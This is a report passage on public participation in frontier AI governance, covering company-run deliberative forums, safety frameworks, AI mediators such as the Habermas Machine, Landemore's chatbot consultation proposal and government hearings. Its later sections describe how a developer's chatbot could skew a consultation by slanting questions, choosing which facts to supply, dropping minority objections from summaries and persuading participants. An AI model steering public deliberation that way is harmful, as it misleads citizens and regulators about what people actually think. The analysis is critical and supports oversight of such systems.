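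The Odyssean Institute points out that such a constitution guides only part of one training stage, so participants had to accept everything else about the model as it was. It also thinks the organisers told participants too little about language models, and cites vague contributions such as "AI should be more convenient". That statement is useless to an engineer. But the institute also lists the statement that a chatbot should say when it does not know something. That request is clear and testable, and people can make it without a technical briefing.

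The Collective Intelligence Project has since drawn closer to Anthropic. In 2025, The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* described Saffron Huang as both a co-founder of the project and a researcher at Anthropic. Her two roles matter to anyone who regards the project as an outside check on the company, though they do not show that anyone steered the 2023 exercise.

### How a deliberative poll works

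Meta's forums use the deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It is meant to find out what people would think about a subject if they had good information and time to discuss it. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how this worked in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The American part went as follows:

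1. The polling firm YouGov recruited adults from its panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys.
2. In the first survey, 4,082 of them gave their opinions, and 1,357 expressed interest in a weekend of discussion. The organisers invited 968 of these and put the other 389 in a control group, which would answer surveys but not deliberate.
3. Participants received briefing materials that explained 38 proposals and gave arguments for and against them. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
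4. Small groups discussed the proposals by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and intervened if anyone was abusive.
5. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all the groups.
6. In the second survey, 393 participants and 238 members of the control group answered the same questions again.

One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. American support for it fell from 43.7% to 34.0%, while opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Participants' average rating of the proposal fell by 0.97 points. The average in the control group, which did not deliberate, also fell, by a little under 0.4 points. The difference of about 0.6 points is the best estimate of the weekend's effect.

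Chang and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind for the US, and only four were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two. The result on past conversations is more reliable than that suggests, because it was also significant at the 1% level and support fell in all four countries. Chang and colleagues add that the opinions that did not change are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

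They also call the participants highly representative of their countries, which is too generous. Weighting can correct for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not for an interest in the subject. Fewer than one in ten of the Americans who answered the first survey went on to take part. Of those who did, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The bias is probably modest, however, because users and non-users mostly held similar views, and the gaps between them generally narrowed during the discussions.

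### Meta's forums, from chatbots to glasses

Meta's first forum, in 2022, drew more than 6,300 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the company's virtual-reality project. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose four countries where it has many users. Majorities in all four accepted chatbots using past conversations if they told the user, and support was slightly higher if users could also delete their history. Participants wanted companies to put privacy and data security first. At a 2024 forum, participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how AI agents should personalise their help.

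The 2025 forum was about AI glasses, a product Meta sells. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. By the end, 85.5% of participants wanted to control when the glasses process and capture anything.

Participants also considered who should decide how people use the glasses in public, and could support more than one answer. After deliberating, 67.9% supported letting individuals decide, 38.9% the government and 23.9% companies. Support for having no rules fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. Fewer than 40% thought the glasses would help them do what they wanted or needed to do, whether in daily life or at work.

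These results are unflattering to Meta, and their publication is evidence against the strong claim that company forums produce whatever results the company wants. A milder form of influence is still possible. In all ten national samples from the forums of 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who saw AI as good for their lives was higher after deliberation than before, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. Participants may simply have learned something, but a weekend spent discussing how best to use a product may also make the product seem normal, and a weekend on agents escaping control might have moved opinion the other way. Despite these gains, the share of Americans who thought, after deliberating, that AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 54.4% in 2023 to 47.2% in 2025.

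It is harder to find out what Meta did with the advice. Rob Sherman, its vice president for AI policy, said the forums help inform how the company innovates, which is too general for an outsider to check. For example, a participant who opposed the chatbot using past conversations without telling users cannot tell from his statement whether Meta changed it in response.

Meta gave up part of its control over two of the seven lines of independence, evidence and membership, when it brought in an advisory committee and an outside polling firm. It shared control of the agenda and kept control of convening and effect.

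### The Industry-Wide Forum

In 2025 Stanford's lab extended the method from one company to six: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. In its announcements, the lab describes the companies as partners but does not give figures for what each contributed.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the US and India deliberated about AI agents in November 2025. Academics and civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefing materials, and some also answered participants' questions.

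Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta's summary does not name any product that Meta or the other companies changed. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join a second, broader forum in 2026. The lab's list of past forums ends in 2025.

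Anthropic does belong to a related group, the Safe AI Agent Consortium, together with Stanford and the six companies from the forum. According to *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), the consortium is writing industry guidelines based on transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Stanford's forums are meant to examine the same three principles and guide the technical and policy work. The public can therefore influence the guidelines, but the core members that write them are companies and a university.

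Cheng and colleagues hope the forums will help society move towards cooperation with AI "rather than resistance or fear". They also argue that agents should gain autonomy gradually, with people approving important steps. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum reached a similar view about approval. They may well have been right, but one of the forum's organisers already favoured that answer, and the agenda was based on the assumption that companies would deploy agents.

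### The Partnership on AI

Each of these forums ended after a short series of discussions, but the Partnership on AI was meant to last. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as a non-profit through which companies, academics and civil-society groups could work out good practice together. The founding companies provided its first funding, and charitable foundations later contributed. The founders promised equal numbers of company and non-company members on the board.

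Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said that civil society had a shrinking role there, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. The two also disagreed about facial recognition. Access Now wanted to ban uses that allow mass surveillance, and the partnership included companies that sold the technology.

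One resignation does not prove that the partnership had no effect, and many other non-profits stayed. The partnership later addressed frontier risk more directly than any of the forums in the table. In October 2023 it published draft guidance on releasing large AI models safely, with stricter advice for more capable ones, and invited public comments, but developers could ignore the guidance. Access Now's complaint suggests that equal numbers on a board do not give civil society equal power if companies can join every discussion without changing what they do.

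### The questions that organisers left out

Neither the agenda of Meta's AI forums nor the guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum covered three issues that a public forum on frontier AI might be expected to discuss: how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, how fast developers should proceed, and whether a company should release a particular model. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI discussed how a chatbot should behave, which assumes that it will be released. OpenAI's grants were also about the behaviour of AI systems, and the grantees had no say in what the company released.

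The closest exception is a 2023 project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked Americans which AI risks worried them most. Ranking risks helps a company decide what to test for first, but not when a risk is too high to go ahead.

The omission is most striking in Meta's 2025 forum. Its briefing materials explained what frontier AI is, and the share of participants who could correctly describe it rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but participants then discussed glasses and data sharing. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had meanwhile shown that its method can handle questions of regulation. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law in October 2025. That law dealt with algorithms that make decisions about consumers, not with frontier models, and Colorado has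 since repealed and replaced it.

There are legitimate reasons to avoid the larger questions. A product team can act on advice about chat histories, but there may be nobody to receive advice on the pace of the whole industry. The subject is also difficult to teach in a weekend. After the 2025 forum, only 13.4% of participants could say what kind of data language models use, and fewer than half knew how AI models learn.

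People can judge whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster is worth a faster cure for a disease without knowing how a model learns, though they need experts to tell them how reliable such an estimate is. The difficulty of the subject is therefore a weaker reason not to consult them than it seems. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums and is now at IBM, proposes that the public set values and priorities, while experts work out how to put them into practice and handle matters beyond public view, such as national security. The acceptable level of risk is a question of values, so the public would decide it under this proposal. But much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities is secret, and a developer could use that secrecy to have experts decide instead.

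### How developers set their own limits

Companies already decide without the public how much risk to accept. The maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm, is called its risk tolerance. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

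Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many frameworks rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. A company that does not state its tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much danger it will accept. But outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is or notice when the company raises it.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies leave themselves discretion over important decisions. For example, a company might write that it "may consider" a pause, without making clear who has the final say. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but commitments this vague are hard to violate. Several companies also measure risk against what their competitors are doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven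 of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The scores apply to written commitments, not to what companies do in practice, and they depend on the assessors' judgement. Frontier AI is also a young industry, while aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores do not simply show that the work is impossible.

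At least two companies in the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere and Microsoft, had published frameworks of this kind. Participants discussed which tasks to hand over to an agent and how closely to supervise it, but the companies could also have asked them to judge the limits in those frameworks.

### Market research or public input

The Odyssean Institute wrote that OpenAI's grant programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". Several features of the later forums also fit this description. Meta chose countries where it had many users and asked about products it sold. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would build trust and "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents. Rose argues that public input will ease people's anxiety about AI and boost its adoption. That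 may be true, but people who think society is adopting AI too fast would probably not see more adoption as a benefit.

Deliberative polls use better methods than ordinary market research. They let outsiders check the materials, present the case against the product, recruit people who have never used anything like it, and publish the results. Companies testing a new product do not usually do all this. Meta's results are therefore reasonable evidence of what informed people want from a chatbot or a pair of glasses. But as with market research, the company can ignore the findings without giving a reason.

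Defenders of these consultations can reply that only developers can change their products immediately. A legislature might take years to pass a law about chat histories, whereas Meta could change the setting in its next update. Anthropic put the public's principle on disability rights into Claude less than five months after publishing its research. Siu (2025) argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* that companies now write the rules for AI behind closed doors, and that the public usually finds out about them only when something has gone wrong. Even a limited consultation lets people comment earlier.

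This defence depends on examples of products that changed, and there are few: one principle at Anthropic, some revisions at OpenAI, and nothing specific in Meta's account of the Industry-Wide Forum. If developers' power to act quickly is a reason to consult the public about chatbot settings, it is a stronger reason to consult the public about releases and training runs, which developers also control and where a mistake could do far more damage. When Anthropic decided by itself in November 2026 to postpone training its next model, it could have asked a sample of the public how long the delay should last, or what should happen before it ended.

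A developer acting alone cannot easily let the public set its pace while its rivals carry on, as the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also pointed out. That is a less convincing reason for six companies in a joint forum to avoid the question. They could at least have asked participants what pace they wanted and passed the answer to governments, without promising to slow down themselves.

People who have worked on these consultations also see their limits. Rose writes that companies and governments treated many early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them separate from their main decisions. Siu thinks competition and internal blind spots often lead companies to put speed ahead of users' preferences, and concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". She wants policymakers to create rules that encourage companies to deliberate with the public.

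## AI systems as the medium of public deliberation

In the consultations that developers have paid for, people mostly ran the discussions about AI. An AI system can also run a discussion by asking the questions, explaining the background, looking for common ground and writing up what people said. When the subject is frontier AI, the system running the discussion is also the product under debate, and the company that made it gains some control over how the discussion is run.

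AI systems are attractive for public deliberation because they could lower its cost. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, because facilitators, venues and participants' time are expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that language models could let far more people take part, since handling each extra contribution takes little computing. They want AI to help people reflect and understand one another, but not to take part in the decision.

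### How the Habermas Machine works

A team mostly from Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people who disagree find common ground. The name refers to Habermas's idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a mediator that deals with each person separately, so members of a group never talk to each other. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

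1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes writing a private opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group.
5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
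6. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements.
7. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the Schulze method as the voting rule. The method compares statements in pairs. Statement A beats statement B if more members prefer A, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method compares the strongest chains of victories. It also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote.

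The rule gives every member an equal vote, but it does not protect minorities. Suppose three of five members rank A first and the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B lower than second. A beats B by three votes to two. Minorities therefore depend on the first model's drafts and the criticism stage for protection. The designers could choose another rule. For an earlier version of the system, researchers tried rules ranging from one that counted everyone's satisfaction equally to one that considered only the least satisfied member.

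The votes in steps 3 and 4 are predictions, which Tessler and colleagues warn may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. They would have an equal vote in theory, but the system would sometimes cast it wrongly. One remedy the researchers suggest is to show members the predictions and let them make corrections.

### What the experiments found

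The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom came from an online research platform. One experiment, with 75 groups, compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. Each mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group who received some training and was promised a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

The margin is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, although members still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

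Group members also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group for and against a proposal, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60. Across three sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase. It may not matter much who mediates, though, because opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

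The minority made up 29% of a group on average. In a computer analysis of the wording, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first group statements and 36% in the revised ones. Yet opinions shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. Both can be true, because a statement can give dissenting opinions more weight while some dissenters change their minds.

The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and produced similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

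This assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine relies on its users already being informed. This limitation matters more for debates about frontier AI than for debates about the voting age. For example, five people who have never heard of the Hugging Face break-in could all endorse a statement about AI agents that leaves it out.

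### Whether agreement is the right goal

The DeepMind team repeated its main results with new groups, but no independent team appears to have replicated them. The team published its data, so outsiders can reanalyse it. Most of the authors worked for a developer that could benefit if governments came to rely on AI mediators.

Critics of the Habermas Machine have focused on its purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it is fair. They accept that private mediation gives people little chance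 to get to know one another. Farrell and Han think continuing relationships hold a public together, so they would consider this a serious loss.

People can also agree more without reasoning better. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses an index that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. The index compares how closely each pair of participants agrees on the arguments with how closely they agree on policy. A group scores well if the two match, even when its members want different policies. Two people who support the same policy for opposite reasons lower the score. The Habermas Machine's groups could have scored well or badly on this index with the same eight-point rise in agreement.

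Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents' reasoning became only slightly more consistent. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together. These results are evidence against replacing the participants with AI agents, but they do not show that an AI mediator fails with a human group, since no humans took part.

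### Polis and the map of disagreement

Participants in Polis, an open-source platform, submit short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot write replies. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements unite the groups and which divide them. It does not try to produce a common statement. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) cites Taiwan's vTaiwan programme, which has used Polis to inform government action.

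Enríquez and colleagues explain that a platform might omit replies because they make it easy to start a quarrel or attack someone personally. But without replies, nobody can ask a participant for reasons or answer an objection. Tessler and colleagues complain that voting on separate statements can fail to capture the reasoning behind people's views.

Polis can identify statements that have support across opinion groups, which a simple vote count can miss. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and their votes reveal one group of 800 and another of 200. One statement has the support of 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 78% overall. Another has the support of 70% of each group. The first statement wins a simple count, but Polis's map of the groups shows that only the second has majority support in both.

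Polis is also easier to check than the Habermas Machine because participants' statements stay in their own words and anyone who has the votes can repeat the analysis. The convener can still influence the result by supplying the first statements or removing later ones. If the convener then uses a language model to write the final report, readers of the report see only the parts of the map that the model includes.

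### Landemore's proposal for a worldwide consultation

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore proposed in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that developers use their own chatbots to consult the world about AI. She was responding to a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed in July. The statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

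She would prefer discussions in person, in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. But she fears there may not be time, and no government or broadcaster can reach as many people as quickly as the AI developers. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, Meta has reported a billion for Meta AI, and Google has reported more than 900 million for Gemini.

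The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. From the answers, AI models would help to draft a constitution for AI. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, as they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore's plan has three tiers:

- Within months, the chatbot consultation would produce an interim draft.
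- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The later tiers are the main safeguard, because people could use them to overrule the chatbots' draft. Landemore also wants the consultation to report regional differences instead of a single global average. She suggests having models from several companies debate one another, which would leave a record of the positions dropped along the way. She also suggests that researchers use tools to look inside the models. Public authorities would fund the assemblies and commit to acting on the results, and the United Nations would convene the last one.

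The precedents she cites are Collective Constitutional AI and a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. She advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, which she says never came close to using the company's full reach. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the same programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and suggested that public participation might come from outside the technology industry.

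Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. She cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often have more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. If one model wrote one draft, she says, the text and its justifications would be "traceable to the same interested party", the laboratory that built the model. Using several models would help somewhat, but a few laboratories would still control them. The magazine's editors disclosed that she had used Claude, itself a developer's product, to work out how the parts of her proposal would fit together and to test some of its claims.

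She answers that many early constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This supports starting with a flawed text only if the people it leaves out can change it later. Under her plan, they could do that only through the second and third tiers, which nobody has yet agreed to fund or convene. If those tiers never happen, companies could present the interim draft as the public's verdict, which might be worse than having no draft.

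The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes (2026) agreed that a few people are making decisions for everyone else, but thought that asking AI companies to fix this fell far short of a solution. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, endorsed the proposal, which had appeared in the magazine he edits. He pointed to Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform on which residents discuss AI's effects on work. A state office runs the platform, not an AI developer, but Tino Cuéllar, who helped design it, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

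### Where a developer could tilt the result

Suppose a developer's chatbot asks its users whether they support a 60-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. The developer could influence the answer at several points, sometimes without meaning to.

A chatbot consultation reaches only the chatbot's users, and a billion users are about one in eight of the world's population. If 40% of users supported the wait but 64% of everyone else did, true support would be 61%. A billion answers from users would give a figure of 40% with almost no random error, while a lottery of 1,000 people from the whole population would usually come within about three points of 61%. The direction of this bias is a guess, but *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially those sceptical of AI. A chatbot consultation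 would therefore tend to miss many of the people most likely to object.

A chatbot that asks the public about AI policy could influence answers through its wording. It could ask whether developers should take 60 days to check that a new model is safe, or whether the law should delay medical research by 60 days. Such bias is harder to spot than in a printed questionnaire, which critics can read and object to, because a chatbot can vary its wording and follow-up questions for each person. Outsiders would need the transcripts to find a pattern.

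AI systems can influence public deliberation through the facts they supply. An AI system may or may not mention the Hugging Face break-in to a user who asks why anyone wants a waiting period. The developer may be the only one who knows about other incidents. Weinberg adds that if an AI system tailors background information to each person, people in the same discussion may have different facts.

Most participants would never read each other's answers, so they would depend on a summary. Suppose 1,000 people discuss whether a developer should release a new agent. 800 would allow it once outside testers approve, while the other 200 want no release until the developer shows that it can shut down every copy. An AI system writes two drafts, one that includes the minority's objection and one that leaves it out, and participants rate both on a scale from 1 to 7.

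| | Draft without the objection | Draft with the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of the 800 | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from each of the 200 | 2 | 5 |
| Average rating | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| People who prefer it | 800 | 200 |
| Lowest rating from anyone | 2 | 5 |

The first draft wins both on average rating and in a vote, so the summary omits the objection raised by 20% of the participants. The developer could truthfully announce that 80% of people preferred this version. If the system instead chose the draft whose lowest rating was highest, the summary would include the objection. The choice of rule therefore determines whether a regulator learns about the demand for a shutdown test.

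A summary can also leave out a minority's reasons when its members give different ones. If the 200 objectors give four reasons, with 50 people giving each, and the system lists only reasons that at least 100 people gave, it will list none of theirs.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 language models summarized 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten questions. The models consistently under-represented minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the summaries. Having another AI model check the summaries is not yet reliable, because general-purpose models' ratings matched people's ratings only weakly.

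The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, so AI drafting does not inevitably neglect minority views. But in a group of five, one dissenter writes a fifth of the text. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages. Participants could inspect the statement at each stage, making omissions easier to notice, but an objection from a single table would still have to remain through three rounds of drafting. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping it, it would reach the final statement only about half the time.

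A developer could report a harmless disagreement in detail and leave out one that threatens its business. For example, it could describe how regions differ on data privacy without mentioning how many people opposed releasing the product at all. Weinberg says that today's tools also tend to smooth over disagreement without being instructed to. In his hypothetical example, people split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, and the summary reports broad agreement on expanding healthcare infrastructure.

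### What the persuasion experiments imply

A chatbot that interviews people might also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes.

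AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

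Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

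In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

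The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a mediator's job is to find out what people think. The experiments therefore do not show that the Habermas Machine or an AI interviewer changes people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which opinions moved. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in political arguments. The assistant improved the conversations without changing anyone's position on policy.

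The persuasion experiments do show that a developer would have an effective way to influence a consultation if it wanted to. Its chatbot could do this without making false claims, for example by answering questions about the 60-day wait with 30 accurate claims about the drawbacks of delay and only five about the risks of going ahead.

These effects fade, but that offers little protection because a consultation records people's answers at the end of the conversation, when they are most affected. A government could then act on opinions that many participants no longer hold.

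Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to persuasive AI would not solve the problem, because the companies that supply the models can still decide which positions the models will produce arguments for. When the debate is about AI developers, those companies are also parties to it.

A convener could measure the chatbot's influence by giving a random tenth of participants the same questions on a plain form. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the chatbot affected the result. It would not prove bad faith, because the participants who used the chatbot might have learned something from it.

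## Hearings, summits and dialogues convened by governments

A government can hold a debate on frontier AI without a developer's money or software, and it can turn the conclusions into law. Some public bodies can also order a company to send a witness. Governments have used these advantages very unevenly since 2023.

| Form and main example | Who was there | Who could question developers | Public record |
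|---|---|---|---|
| Closed meeting: the US Senate's AI Insight Forums | Guests whom senators chose | Other guests | The organiser's opening remarks |
| Joint drafting: the EU code of practice | Almost 1,000 participants | The independent experts who wrote the code | Three drafts and a final text |
| International conference: the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue | Governments, companies and some civil-society groups | Other delegates | Speeches and joint statements |
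| Compelled testimony: the New York City Council hearing | Developers, former employees and city officials | Council members | Public testimony under oath |

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He thought ordinary hearings, which center on senators' questions, would not work for such a complicated subject. According to VentureBeat, he wanted leading figures to talk to one another and seek a consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". The first forum, on 13 September, had 22 guests.

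| Affiliation | Guests |
|---|---|
| Technology companies, current leaders | 10 |
| Technology companies, former chief executives | 2 |
| Trade associations for aerospace and film | 2 |
| Trade unions | 3 |
| Civil rights organisations | 2 |
| Non-profits concerned with technology | 2 |
| Universities | 1 |

Current and former technology leaders made up just over half the guest list. Eight guests came from unions, civil rights groups, non-profits and a university, so critics of the companies were also present. Nobody attended as an ordinary member of the public.

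*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. All 100 senators could attend, but they could not question the guests directly. Schumer's office released his opening remarks. The public learned the rest from a participant who spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules. The participant said that IBM's chief executive had opposed licensing AI systems, a policy other companies favoured, and that there was broad support for independent assessments. A company could therefore support such assessments at the forum and later lobby against them without voters being able to quote its earlier statements.

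Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to question the executives in public, and Republican senator Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". In June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, had written to Schumer to object to earlier closed briefings. It argued that the public should be able to read about any risks senators had identified.

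Senator Todd Young, a co-organiser, replied that the format let senators explore the subject in depth and left the usual committees in charge of any legislation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in private, but nobody can then hold them to what they say. Open hearings do not guarantee tough questions either. When Sam Altman testified at one that spring, the committee's chairman praised him as an executive who "cares deeply and intensely".

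The senators held nine forums. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions about regulation to Senate committees. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI since. Closing the forums to the public may not explain this, because Congress also failed to pass the main bills on social media after years of public hearings.

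### Drafting the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but describes many of those duties broadly. The European Commission invited outsiders to help write a code of practice with the details. Almost 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, joined when the work began in September 2024. They divided into four working groups led by 13 independent experts, who wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts before the Commission published the final code in July 2025.

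Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the largest companies a structural advantage. Most other participants had to send written comments or attend online meetings with hundreds of people, where few could speak.

There is a reasonable case for holding separate workshops with developers. Experts drafting a rule on testing need to know whether developers can run the test, and developers may be the only ones who can tell them. But no critic is present at these workshops to dispute a developer's claim that a test is impossible. Organisers could have addressed this problem by publishing such claims and asking the other participants to reply.

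Civil-society groups also disliked a change in the third draft, which moved threats to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. Anyone could see the change by comparing drafts, but could not tell from the drafts alone who had argued for it.

Industry complained that the code asked too much. Meta refused to sign, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. One side may have been right, so complaints from both sides do not prove that the code was balanced.

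The code is more closely tied to law than anything the Insight Forums produced. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in the Act either way, and following the code is a simpler way to show compliance than finding their own. Developers therefore had a strong reason to take part and to influence the wording.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited between 100 and 150 people from governments, companies, universities and a few civil-society groups. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity because the workers and communities most affected by AI had so little part in it.

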